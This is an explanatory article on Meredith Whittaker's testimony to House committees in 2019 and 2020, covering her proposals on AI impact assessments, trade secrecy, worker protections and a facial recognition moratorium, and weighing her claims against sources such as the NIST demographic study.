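# Meredith Whittaker's testimony to Congress on AI, 2019 and 2020

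## The two hearings and Whittaker's position at each

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University and an organizer of the 2018 employee walkout at Google, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before two committees of the US House of Representatives. On 26 June 2019, she appeared before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Her *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) asked lawmakers to require algorithmic impact assessments, which review a system's likely effects, before anyone buys or uses the system. These assessments would include input from the people it would affect. She also asked lawmakers to make technology companies waive trade secrecy (the legal protection for confidential business information) where it hinders oversight, to require public disclosure of the AI systems involved in decisions about consumers, and to strengthen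 protections for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors at technology companies. On 15 January 2020, she appeared before the Committee on Oversight and Reform. Her second *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020) called for a moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings. It would apply to both governments and companies until the risks had been fully studied and adequate regulation was in place.

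Whittaker left Google between the two hearings, so the description "former Google employee" fits only the second. She still worked there at the first, on 26 June 2019. In January 2020 she wrote that she had left in July 2019 after thirteen years. The Daily Maverick (2019) quoted a tweet by Chris Lu, a Google software engineer, announcing her "final day at Google". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019), Lu posted it on the Monday, which was 15 July, nineteen days after the first hearing. Business Insider noted that a Google spokeswoman had confirmed the departure to Bloomberg.

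In the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced Whittaker as a research scientist at New York University and co-director of AI Now, with "over a decade of experience working in the industry". Neither Johnson's introduction nor Whittaker's opening statement mentioned Google. But in her written testimony, Whittaker said that she had "proudly organized with fellow tech workers at Google and beyond", and the footnote to that sentence cited a press article about how Google was treating her. Anyone who read the full document could work out her connection to the company.

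### Google, AI Now and the walkout

Whittaker founded and ran the Open Research Group at Google. SiliconANGLE gave her title there as program manager. She later said she also led efforts at the company to examine the ethics and fairness of AI systems. In 2016 she and the researcher Kate Crawford founded AI Now, which Whittaker described to Congress as the first university institute for the study of AI's social implications. The institute worked on bias and inclusion, safety and critical infrastructure, rights and liberties, and labor.

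Whittaker held both positions for about three years, with Google's knowledge. In The Hill's *Organizers of Google walkout say they’ve been targeted for retribution*, an unnamed company source said that part of her job had been to apply AI Now's research to Google's work on AI and ethics, though that partnership had "not come to fruition".

Google employees had been protesting for some time before the walkout of 1 November 2018. Under pressure from them, the company dropped a Pentagon AI contract and a search project for China, according to the Daily Maverick. Whittaker had criticized the Pentagon work, known as Project Maven, in which Google supplied AI to flag images in drone footage for human review. The walkout itself was a response to press reports that Google had paid large sums to executives accused of sexual harassment. Whittaker was one of the six women who organized it, and some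 20,000 employees took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019). *Google Employees Are Staging Walk-Outs Over Sexual Harassment Across the Globe* (Meyer, 2018) reported that day that management had approved the walkout.

The organizers wanted an end to forced arbitration, under which employees must take complaints to a private arbitrator and cannot sue, and they wanted this for temporary workers and contractors as well. They also demanded:

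- a commitment to end inequity in pay and opportunity, with company data on pay gaps open to all employees and contractors;
- a public report on sexual harassment at Google, including exit packages for executives;
- a clear process for reporting misconduct anonymously;
- a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.

A year later the Los Angeles Times compared each demand with Google's response. The company had moved furthest on arbitration, which it made optional first for individual harassment and assault claims and then, from February 2019, for all full-time employees. It agreed to a harassment report, but only an internal one. It did not respond to the demands to share pay data with employees and give them a seat on the board.

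The dispute over retaliation began on 22 April 2019, when Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, a fellow organizer in marketing at YouTube, circulated an open letter inside Google that ten other employees also signed. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes the letter. Earlier that month, Google had disbanded a new AI ethics council after employees, including Whittaker, objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker wrote that Google then told her her role would change dramatically and that she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics, both at the company and at AI Now, if she wanted to stay. She also said her manager had blocked a transfer. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she was told she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to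 her, and that management reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

Google denied all of it. A spokesperson told Kowitt, "There has been no retaliation here," and said the company regularly reassigns and reorganizes staff as its business needs change. The company source who spoke to The Hill said Whittaker could keep working with AI Now, but in her personal time, and that her new role, which centered on open-source work, was "not a demotion".

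Despite the denial, in both accounts Google told Whittaker in April 2019 to stop spending company time on AI Now. The accounts differ over the motive and over whether telling her to do the research on her own time amounted to telling her to abandon it. Her role changed after she protested against the council, which is consistent with her accusation but does not prove it. The only detailed defense of Google came from someone The Hill did not name, and the reporting at the time relied on what the two parties said.

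The dispute matters to the June hearing whichever side was right. Nine weeks after the letter, Whittaker recommended that Congress protect whistleblowers and objectors in technology companies, a subject she knew at first hand and had a personal stake in.

### What a House hearing can and cannot do

Committees hold hearings to gather information, which often shapes legislation even when the hearing is not about a particular bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A hearing does not itself change the law. Hudiburg (2025), in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, distinguishes hearings from business meetings, or markups, where committee members take up and amend bills. A bill that clears its committee must still pass the House and the Senate and, ordinarily, obtain the president's signature. A witness's recommendation is not binding,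 and a chair's promise of a bill carries only slightly more weight.

Witnesses submit a full written statement, which committees usually want 24 to 48 hours ahead so that staff can summarize it and draft questions. At the hearing they give a short oral summary, for which Whittaker had five minutes each time. Every committee member may then question each witness for five minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes these rules, along with the "truth in testimony" rule, which requires nongovernmental witnesses to declare federal grants and contracts. As the Service described it, that rule concerned federal money, so it would not have required Whittaker to name Google as her employer.

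In her five-minute opening speech in 2019, Whittaker listed failures of AI systems without time to give evidence. Her written statement has more than seventy footnotes, so readers can check her sources. Some of the claims are stronger than the sources support. She told the committee that medical diagnostic systems "don't work for dark-skinned patients", but the source she cited is a magazine article with a headline saying that AI dermatology *could* leave such patients behind, which is a warning about one specialty. The written statement also describes an Arkansas system that, because of an error, allotted too little home care to chronically ill Medicaid patients, some of whom could not reach food or turn themselves in bed. This is probably the most concrete harm in the document, but she did not mention it in her opening speech.

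Readers who rely on the transcripts alone can easily miss this, because neither transcript includes the text of the written statements. The 2019 volume reproduces them only as images, which are missing from the text version, and the 2020 volume gives only a reference to an online repository.

The oversight committee swore in its whole panel in 2020, while the transcript of the science committee's 2019 hearing contains no oath. Most House committees rarely swear in witnesses, though some do so by tradition.

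### The science committee, June 2019

Johnson opened the first hearing by saying that the committee had met to learn about AI's societal impacts and ethical implications. She criticized the Trump administration's recent executive order on American leadership in AI and its recent update to the government's research plan, saying that both approached ethics "as an add-on", if they mentioned it at all. Jim Baird, speaking for the Republicans, welcomed the administration's priorities and said that the committee would work over the following months toward bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy. He named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy as the agencies through which the committee could act.

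All three agencies fund or carry out research, or set technical standards. Whittaker mostly asked for laws that would impose duties on companies and protect their workers. The committee could publicize her ideas, but its agencies were poorly placed to carry most of them out.

The other three witnesses, as they appear in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, brought requests that sat closer to the committee's remit:

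- Jack Clark, policy director of the AI laboratory OpenAI, wanted the government to build its own tests and benchmarks for AI systems, possibly through NIST, and to fund research across disciplines.
- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a graduate researcher at MIT, had co-authored an audit in which an Amazon product made no errors on white men but got 31 percent of women of color wrong, and proposed a 0.5 percent revenue tax on six large technology companies to pay for AI research in the public interest.
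- Georgia Tourassi, who directed the Health Data Sciences Institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described AI tools for cancer surveillance and offered the national laboratories as neutral places to test algorithms on sensitive data.

Clark also mentioned algorithmic impact assessments approvingly, as one of the tools that government, universities and industry might develop together. Whittaker wanted the law to require them. Two of the panel's witnesses were from AI developers, though to the audience Clark would have looked like the only one.

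### The oversight committee, January 2020

The second hearing had a narrower subject, facial recognition, and was the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's third on the technology in that Congress. Carolyn Maloney, the chair, reviewed the earlier two at the start of the transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020). On 22 May 2019 the committee had heard how the technology could affect civil rights and liberties, and on 4 June 2019 how widely federal, state and local bodies used it and how little they disclosed. The third hearing examined how companies develop, use and sell the technology, and how they work with government customers. Maloney also discussed a NIST report from December 2019, which found that commercial algorithms misidentified racial minorities, women, children and elderly people at substantially higher rates.

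Maloney promised to introduce and mark up legislation "in the very near future", and the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, said he wanted a bill too, though not quite the same one. His urgent concern was government use, and he said he had no intention of "unnecessarily hampering" private technology. His colleague Mark Meadows warned against dwelling on false positives, in which a system matches images of two different people. He expected engineers to eliminate these within months, and he worried more about what the government would do with a system that worked. Whittaker shared that worry, but the halt she proposed also covered companies, which went well beyond what Jordan was offering.

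Four witnesses joined her on the panel:

- Brenda Leong, senior counsel and director of AI and ethics at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, recommended express consent as the default for commercial systems that identify people or verify who they are.
- Charles Romine directed the Information Technology Laboratory at NIST, the agency behind the December report.
- Daniel Castro was vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and director of its Center for Data Innovation.
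- Jake Parker was senior director of government relations at the Security Industry Association, a trade group.

Leong and Whittaker defined facial recognition differently. Leong told the members that not every camera-based system is a facial recognition system, and she reserved the term for systems that create a unique template of a face and store it in a database. Whittaker used it for detecting a face, identifying or verifying it, and inferring traits such as emotion from it, arguing that vendors often package these functions together and train them on the same data. The moratorium she proposed would therefore cover more systems than it would under Leong's definition.

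Maloney introduced Whittaker as co-founder and co-director of AI Now and, like Johnson before her, did not mention Google. This time, Whittaker's written statement made her connection to the company explicit. In its second paragraph, she said that she had been "a long-time tech worker" until recently and had helped lead worker organizing at Google against unethical uses of its technology and against workplace bias and discrimination.

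## Her case on corporate power, secrecy and workers

At the June 2019 hearing, Johnson asked the panel how AI differed from quantum science and the other emerging technologies the committee had dealt with. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, Whittaker replied that AI was "a profoundly corporate set of technologies" and that companies generally deploy it to maximize revenue and profit. Nearly all her requests to Congress that day rest on this description.

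### Who owns the data and the computers

Whittaker acknowledged in her written testimony that the core techniques of AI, including neural networks, were already decades old. The change was in the supply of data and computing power, and she held that only a handful of major technology companies had enough of either. She did not think startups changed this, because most of them rented computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and they struggled to get data, which they scraped from the web, bought from brokers or obtained through deals in fields such as healthcare. Even the US government, she wrote, hired companies like Amazon partly because it could not easily build what they offered.

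She cited no source for any of these claims, but Jack Clark, another witness at the hearing, offered some support. He told the committee that OpenAI had measured a more than 300,000-fold increase over six years in the computing power used to train certain AI systems, and that most of the investment came from industry. Costs rising at that rate will shut out most universities and small companies, though the figure does not show how many large companies remain in the field.

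By 2026 the claim had held up only in part. Two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the leading developers of AI models, and neither is one of the three cloud companies she named. But both rent computing from those companies, much as she had described. In November 2025 OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement to use Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

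Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are clearer evidence against her argument. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, researchers with enough hardware could run, alter and test it without asking permission. They still could not see its training data, and few could have afforded to train a comparable model. Access to finished models has spread much further than her account would suggest, but few organizations still have the means to build the largest ones.

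### Secret contracts and outside testing

Whittaker then described what she called "AI as a service", in which a large technology company licenses a model to another business, often under a nondisclosure agreement, and that business uses it on its own customers. Those customers may not know that AI played any part in a decision about them, let alone that Google or Amazon built the model. Engineers at the large companies often do not know where their work ends up either.

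Whittaker gave the example of a Brooklyn landlord who had decided to install facial recognition at the entrance to rent-stabilized buildings. The tenants heard about the plan from the state housing agency, whose approval he needed. She pointed out that tenants in a building without that requirement might not have found out until the landlord had signed the contract.

She went further in her opening statement, telling the committee that corporate secrecy laws "make independent testing and auditing nearly impossible". That is too strong, since Joy Buolamwini, who sat on the same panel, had audited products from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii. An Amazon vice president did then try to discredit her work, which is a reason to protect auditors. The footnote to the same claim in Whittaker's written testimony is also a poor fit, as it cites a 2016 TechCrunch article whose headline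 is about monopoly.

A narrower version of her argument about secrecy holds up better. Outsiders can often test a product that anyone can buy, but they cannot easily find out who is using it, on whom, or with what data. In two cases Whittaker cited, people had to sue to see how a public body was making decisions about them. Legal Aid of Arkansas managed to audit the state's faulty home-care system only after suing. In a 2017 case, Houston teachers challenged evaluation scores that they could not check because the school district's vendor treated its formula as a trade secret. A federal judge let their due process claim go ahead.

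Whittaker argued that because so little is open to inspection, the public learns about AI mainly from the companies' marketing departments, and about its "darker side" from researchers, journalists and whistleblowers. She described Gaggle, which monitors students' communications for school districts and advertises that it can detect threats and mental health problems. Much of what it flagged was minor, such as swearing in private messages, and in one district it flagged more than a dozen students for messages containing the word "gay". When Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked why the country was overconfident about AI, Whittaker blamed this kind of marketing and proposed applying truth-in-advertising law to it, with penalties for claims that a company could not back up.

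### Ethics principles and Dragonfly

By 2019 many technology companies had responded to criticism with ethical principles and review boards. Whittaker called these a positive start, but objected that no public body enforced them and no company had attached clear consequences to breaking them. An outsider could compare a decision with the principles afterwards, but could not reverse it or see how the company had reached it. She also suspected that principles helped companies put off regulation by letting them admit to a problem without giving up any control over it.

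Her example was Google, which promised in its June 2018 AI principles not to pursue technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Less than two months later, The Intercept reported from leaked documents that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Human rights organizations condemned the project as a violation of human rights law, and therefore of Google's own principles. Employees protested, and by the end of the year there were signs that Google had dropped it. Whittaker wrote that the company never explained why it had kept developing Dragonfly after making the promise.

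This supports her claim that nobody outside Google could enforce the promise. It is weaker evidence that the principles made no difference, because critics quoted them against the company, which may have strengthened the protest. Whittaker credited worker organizing, a movement she belonged to, but the record she cited does not separate the effect of organizing from that of the principles. Later events also support her claim about enforcement. In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles, without needing anyone's permission, and removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue.

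### The four recommendations and McNerney's objection

Whittaker's four recommendations follow from this argument. Impact assessments would give the public a say before an agency or company commits to a system. The disclosure rule would cover vendors as well as systems, so people could find out which system had judged them and who had made it. Protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors would preserve what she described as an existing source of information.

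Whittaker proposed giving public bodies that buy AI the right to demand that vendors waive trade secrecy claims before signing a contract. She also wanted to limit these claims "across the board", to help state and federal agencies enforce consumer protection law.

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, told her that opening up companies' trade secrets "sounds great" but would be difficult in practice, and asked how companies could do it without losing ground, especially to China. Whittaker answered that she did not want companies to "throw open the door" to everyone. She wanted waivers for independent auditors, for researchers examining bias, fairness and inaccuracy, and for people studying the settings in which businesses license and apply AI. She said of the licensing contracts that the public would not even know that Amazon had licensed facial recognition to another organization.

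Whittaker's reply is convincing on contracts. A Chinese competitor gains little technical knowledge from learning that a particular police department or landlord is an Amazon customer, but that may be the most important fact of all for the people on camera. The reply is weaker on source code, model parameters and training data, which a rival could use. Auditors could have access to these without making them public, so her reply answers the objection in principle. But she did not say who would qualify as an auditor or researcher, what duty of confidentiality they would owe, or how much they could publish. She also called the measure "a nudge from regulators", although it would be a legal requirement. McNerney thanked her and moved on, so nobody pressed her on the details.

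### Workers under algorithmic management

Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the panel what AI would do to jobs. Clark warned that nobody had the data to give her a number. Whittaker talked instead about what was already happening to people at work, particularly algorithmic management, the use of software to set targets, monitor workers or discipline them. She cited Cogito, whose software analyzes call-center workers' tone of voice, prompts them to sound more empathetic or to close the call, and sends their managers a ranking. She also cited Amazon's warehouses, where she said algorithms set productivity rates to "extract more and more labor".

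Conor Lamb, a Pennsylvania Democrat, later raised the concern that employers might use AI to disrupt union organizing, or that a union might have to bargain over a system without the data to understand it. Whittaker said that workers had "basically no protections" for their privacy, attributing the point to Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Jason Schultz. She described software that supposedly predicts from a person's typing whether they are likely to quit, which she called pseudoscientific but powerful, because managers act on it. She asked for stronger privacy protections, standards that let workers contest automated judgments, and enforceable scientific validation.

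Her four recommendations include none of those three requests. The disclosure rule covers decisions about consumers, so it would not cover a warehouse's decisions about its workers. She did not say that a union could use the waiver of trade secrecy to get the data Lamb had in mind. The impact assessment is the only one of the four that would clearly cover a system like Amazon's.

Her account of that system was partly right. She told Lamb that Amazon's algorithm could automatically dismiss workers who missed their rate too often. Her claim was based on a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, in which a lawyer for Amazon defended a dismissal. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019) quoted the lawyer as writing that the system "automatically generates any warnings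 or terminations", without input from supervisors. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of its workforce, for inefficiency in just over a year, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

Amazon denied firing anyone this way. It said the lawyer's statements about the system's power were wrong and that it was working to correct the record, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Even by the lawyer's account, managers could stop a warning if they accepted a worker's explanation. Motherboard later obtained guidelines for one warehouse that put managers in charge of issuing warnings, but on a fixed scale: a first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes of "time off task", and a final one for an hour or more in a day. Amazon said that under 1 percent of its dismissals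 in 2019 were for time off task or missed rates. That figure is hard to compare with the Baltimore one because it covers a different year and is a share of dismissals, not of the workforce.

The words of Amazon's own lawyer gave Whittaker good evidence, but she presented a disputed claim as settled two months after the company had denied it. The guidelines suggest that a person was involved, though perhaps without much discretion.

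Her claim to Lamb that workers had to wear a wrist sensor was less well supported. Amazon had patented a tracking wristband, but in a statement published by GeekWire it described the device as an idea, "if implemented in the future", and said employees used handheld scanners.

She also told Sherrill that workers in Michigan had walked out over "inhumane algorithmic management". Her written testimony had placed the protest in Minneapolis, but it was at an Amazon warehouse in Shakopee, a suburb of the city. Labor Notes' *Minnesota Amazon Workers Walk Off the Job over Speed-Up* reports that more than 50 workers there left their shifts early for a rally in December 2018, and that about half of the 60 people shelving goods on the night shift walked out for three hours on 7 March 2019. The mistake does not affect her point, because the workers' grievances were the ones she described. They had to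 complete 240 to 250 tasks an hour, while the permitted error rate had fallen from one item in 1,000 to one in 2,200. Less than two weeks after she testified, workers there announced another strike, timed for Amazon's Prime Day sale, according to MPR News' *Amazon Minnesota warehouse workers plan 'Prime Day' strike* (2019).

### What an impact assessment would ask

Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, asked what Congress could do about AI in the workplace, and Whittaker took her through AI Now's framework for algorithmic impact assessments. It had three steps:

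1. Review what goes into the system: its data, its design and the incentives behind it.
2. Examine the setting where someone plans to use it. For a workplace algorithm, that means asking whether it serves to extract more profit and whether its design protects labor rights, and deciding how to measure such things.
3. Consult the people who will live with the consequences, since they will know how the system works in practice.

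The Shakopee warehouse shows why she called the third step critical. In the first step, a reviewer would find a count of tasks and errors. In the second, the reviewer might notice that the count doesn't account for why someone stops working. But many of the workers were practicing Muslims who prayed five times a day, and Amazon often counted that time against their rate. Anyone on the night shift could have explained this to an engineer, who would see only a slow worker in the numbers.

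Whittaker wrote that the model was based on reviews used in environmental protection, human rights and data protection, and that Canada had adopted it. She also wrote that it required continued monitoring after a system was in use. AI Now had designed it for government agencies, which already answer to the public in some way. Extending it to private companies, as she proposed, is a bigger change than she made it sound. She did not say who would review a company's assessment, or what would happen if the workers said no and the company wanted to go ahead.

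### The people who build the systems

Whittaker also wanted technology workers to have a voice. She told Lamb that many of them refused to help build systems for surveillance and control, and that she had taken part in "a number of these organizing efforts". In her written testimony she called such organizing one of the main checks on harmful AI. Protest had already led Google to change course over the Pentagon contract and after the walkout.

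Whittaker also raised the makeup of this workforce, because she believed that a narrow group of designers would overlook harm to everyone else. She told the committee that AI Now had spent a year studying diversity in the industry, and gave the example that in 2018 the share of women in computer science professions "dropped below 1960 levels". The share did fall over a long period, but the date is doubtful. *Solving the Equation* (Corbett and Hill, 2015) reports that women made up 26 percent of computing professionals in 2013, about the same as in 1960. The Census Bureau (2013) reports a peak of 34 percent in 1990 and a fall to 27 percent by 2011. The share had therefore returned to its 1960 level at least five years before 2018, and neither source shows it dropping below that level.

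The figures in her written testimony are easier to trace. For example, she wrote that women made up 10 percent of AI research staff at Google and 15 percent at Facebook. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), an AI Now study that mainly reviewed existing research, gives the same two figures, which came from a magazine article.

When McNerney asked how to diversify the workforce, Whittaker called for mandatory pay equity and transparency, and for better protection for victims of sexual harassment. She also said that contract workers made up more than half of Google's workforce, in every kind of job, and lacked the security to push back against unfair treatment. She did not mention that she worked at Google. Her figure was correct. Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 full-time employees in March 2019, according to an internal document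 described in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. Contractors were therefore 54 percent of the total. *How Does Google Treat Its Temp Workers?* (Shoot, 2018) cites a 2018 report in which they already outnumbered employees.

The details support the rest of what she said. Contractors' pay ranged from $16 an hour for reviewing content to $125 for senior software development, so not all of them were in service jobs. Most of the roughly 250 people preparing language data for one of Google's speech-recognition projects were contractors, many of them with doctorates in linguistics. Mindy Cruz, a temporary recruiter, told the newspaper that she had not reported a manager's harassment because she feared losing her job, and that he had her dismissed anyway. Google fired the manager after she complained. By then the company had promised contractors in the United States better terms,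 which it lists as including healthcare, paid leave and a $15 minimum wage. Those benefits do little for a contractor who is afraid to report a manager.

Her fourth recommendation was meant for people in that position, but it is the least developed of the four. She explained at some length why whistleblowers serve the public but said very little about what the law should do for them. She did not define a conscientious objector, and she argued mostly for protecting people who reveal a project, although an objector may only decline to work on it.

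American law already protected some of this activity. In April 2020 Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two prominent internal critics who had raised concerns about the treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic. A year later, the National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal because the law protects employees who press for changes to their workplace (Day, 2021, *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*). But that case concerned working conditions. The same protection is much harder to apply to an engineer who refuses to build a censored search engine, because the engineer is objecting to the product.

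## Her case for halting facial recognition

In June 2019 Whittaker asked Congress to open AI systems to inspection. In January 2020 she asked it to halt many uses of one kind of system until researchers had established whether it could be safe at all. Whittaker made five points in her written testimony:

1. Facial recognition reflects and amplifies discrimination, and making it accurate for everyone would not fix that.
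2. Public and private uses are hard to separate, because companies build most of the systems that governments use.
3. Affect recognition, software that claims to read emotion, personality or other inner states from a face, has no sound scientific support.
4. Technical standards help, but they cannot make the technology just, and weak ones can hide harm.
5. Governments and companies should both halt its use in sensitive social and political settings.

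She then made six recommendations. Waivers of trade secrecy and mandatory impact assessments came from her June testimony, although she now also wanted communities to have a say in whether anyone used a system on them. She had also raised truth-in-advertising rules in one of her answers in June. The new requests were the moratorium, a ban on affect recognition in important decisions such as hiring and insurance pricing, and biometric privacy laws modeled on the one in Illinois, which lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. She wanted those laws to cover governments as well.

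She did not say exactly which areas the moratorium would cover. In one passage she applied it to criminal justice, health care, education, employment and the use of public space, and in another to surveillance, policing, education and employment. Neither list includes housing, although her main example came from an apartment complex. Both lists were only examples, so she probably meant to include housing, but anyone drafting a bill would have needed to confirm that with her.

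### Why accuracy would not be enough

Most of her argument depends on the first point, that the people who buy facial recognition are seldom the people it is used on. Employers, landlords and police choose the system, and workers, tenants and suspects live with the results. If the buyer means to do harm, a more accurate system makes that easier. Whittaker quoted the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called the technology "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

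Whittaker returned to the Brooklyn landlord, who wanted to replace key fobs at Atlantic Plaza Towers with a facial recognition system from StoneLock. The tenants filed a challenge with the state housing agency in April 2019. They asked who would own their face data, how the landlord would store it and whether he could share it. They cited research showing that commercial systems made more mistakes on women and on Black and Latinx people, groups that lived in the buildings. They also said the landlord had already used video footage to harass and monitor them.

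StoneLock claimed that its system was free of bias but, according to Whittaker, offered no evidence. Even if it had proved the claim, that would have answered only the tenants' worry about misidentification. A system that recognizes every tenant is more useful to a landlord looking for grounds to evict people.

The tenants won in November 2019, two months before the hearing, when the landlord dropped the plan. Whittaker did not mention this outcome. The system was never used, so the case shows what tenants feared, but not that those fears would have come true. It supports her claim that people who learn of such a plan in time can stop it, although tenants whose landlords need no state approval might not learn of it in time.

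### Ring and police access to private cameras

Whittaker used Ring, Amazon's video doorbell, to show how private surveillance reaches the police. Amazon had partnered with at least 400 police departments, whose officers encouraged residents to install the cameras. In return, the police got a dashboard where they could request video from inside private property without a warrant. Residents could refuse, and the police did not get a live feed. The public learned about these arrangements from journalists who had filed freedom of information requests.

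In January 2020, Whittaker's main example of the blurred line was Ring, a camera network that, as she acknowledged, did not yet include facial recognition. As evidence that Ring would add it, she cited an Amazon patent application and a report of plans for neighborhood "watch lists". Amazon added an optional facial recognition feature to Ring in December 2025.

Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, brought up the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray. According to the committee's transcript, Whittaker said that Baltimore police had used a private service, Geofeedia, to collect Instagram photos from the protests, then run the photos through privately developed facial recognition software to find people with outstanding warrants. A rule that covered only the police would have let both companies keep building and selling these tools.

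### HireVue and affect recognition

HireVue sold employers a system that scored video interviews. According to Whittaker, it used technology licensed from Affectiva to analyze candidates' facial movements, speech and tone of voice, and compared them with recordings of workers the employer considered successful. When Deb Haaland, a New Mexico Democrat, asked about bias in hiring, Whittaker described a feedback loop. If a bank has mostly promoted white men, the software treats them as the model of a good employee and marks down candidates who look or behave differently. She also cited a warning that the method would penalize people whose disabilities affect their face or voice, such as stroke survivors.

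Whittaker cited a scientific review of more than a thousand papers, led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett's team concluded that it was "premature" to use the technology to infer people's feelings from their facial movements. Angry people do not always scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Whittaker also cited a test in which two commercial programs rated 400 photos of professional basketball players and gave Black players more negative emotional scores on average, regardless of how much they smiled.

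The review is strong evidence against claims that software can detect anger or fear. It applies less directly to HireVue, which was trying to predict job performance. A facial movement could in theory correlate with good performance even if it revealed nothing about emotion. But HireVue would have had to prove that, and even if it did, Whittaker's worry that the software would copy past hiring decisions would remain.

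Nobody on the panel defended affect recognition against her. Leong, who disagreed with Whittaker about much else, wrote in *Written Statement of Brenda Leong* (2020) that emotion detection systems rested largely on "bad or incomplete and unproven science". In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments the previous year, saying that it added little to what the company could learn from candidates' words. Dropping facial analysis removed the part of the system with the weakest scientific support, but HireVue still scored candidates' words, and an algorithm that learns from past hires can favor people who talk like them.

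### How a benchmark can mislead

Developers measure the accuracy of facial recognition software by running it on a standard set of images, called a benchmark. For years the best known was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of more than 13,000 news photos from 2002 to 2004. Whittaker wrote that 77 percent of the images showed men and 81 percent showed light-skinned people. If so, at least 58 percent showed light-skinned men, which supports her description of the set as mainly white men.

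If a system were right 99 percent of the time on light-skinned faces and 90 percent of the time on darker ones, it would score about 97 percent on a benchmark in which about 80 percent of the faces were light-skinned. The developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a customer could not tell from it that the error rate was ten times as high for darker faces.

A more diverse benchmark would expose the gap, but Whittaker objected to relying on one for two reasons. First, someone has to collect the additional faces, often from people with good reason to distrust the project. She cited a report that people working on a Google project had offered homeless people with darker skin $5 for their face data. Second, even a good benchmark tests only the software. She feared "checkbox certification", in which a vendor passes a narrow test and then presents the product as safe and fair for any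 use. With such a certificate, StoneLock could have told the Brooklyn tenants that the government had approved its system, even though their landlord's intentions had not changed.

### The NIST study

The NIST report of December 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), was based on a far larger test. It compared how well algorithms performed on people of different sex, age, and race or country of birth. Charles Romine, whose laboratory at NIST produced the study, told the committee that it covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

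One of the two tasks in the study was one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person, as when unlocking a phone or checking a passport. Most algorithms produced more false positives for Asian, African American and Native American faces than for white ones, and more for women, children and the elderly. False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters, although the researchers did not investigate causes.

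In one-to-many searches, which police use to identify an unknown face, most algorithms had the highest false positive rates for African American women. But some of the most accurate algorithms had similar rates for every group. Romine advised people to "know the algorithm" and the setting before judging any system.

Whittaker told the committee that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people. NIST had compared false-positive rates, which isn't quite the same as comparing accuracy. If a system's false-positive rate rises from 0.01 to 1 percent, it makes 100 times as many of those mistakes but still correctly rejects 99 percent of mismatched pairs. She also did not mention that NIST found no detectable gap in some algorithms.

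Amazon's software was not in the study, so the public had no NIST results for a product that the company was selling to police. Whittaker told Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, that Amazon had refused to submit the software, claiming that it could not adapt it to NIST's requirements. She found this hard to believe of a company that had managed "some other pretty incredible feats". Amazon did face a technical obstacle. According to Castro (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, NIST accepted only pre-compiled software, which kept out many companies that run their systems in the cloud. Romine said that talks with Amazon had been going on for some months.

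NIST has continued testing, and its *FRTE Demographics* page, whose main table dates from March 2025, shows how false positives and missed matches in one-to-one systems vary by age, sex and race. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. In a presentation covering one Denver developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, NIST described "broad durable gains" but warned about the use of legacy algorithms. A police department still running software from 2018 would not benefit from later improvements.

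### What the 96 percent measures

Whittaker also wrote that eight police trials in London had "an average 96% error rate". Her source was a briefing by Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. The figure is the share of the system's matches that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified.

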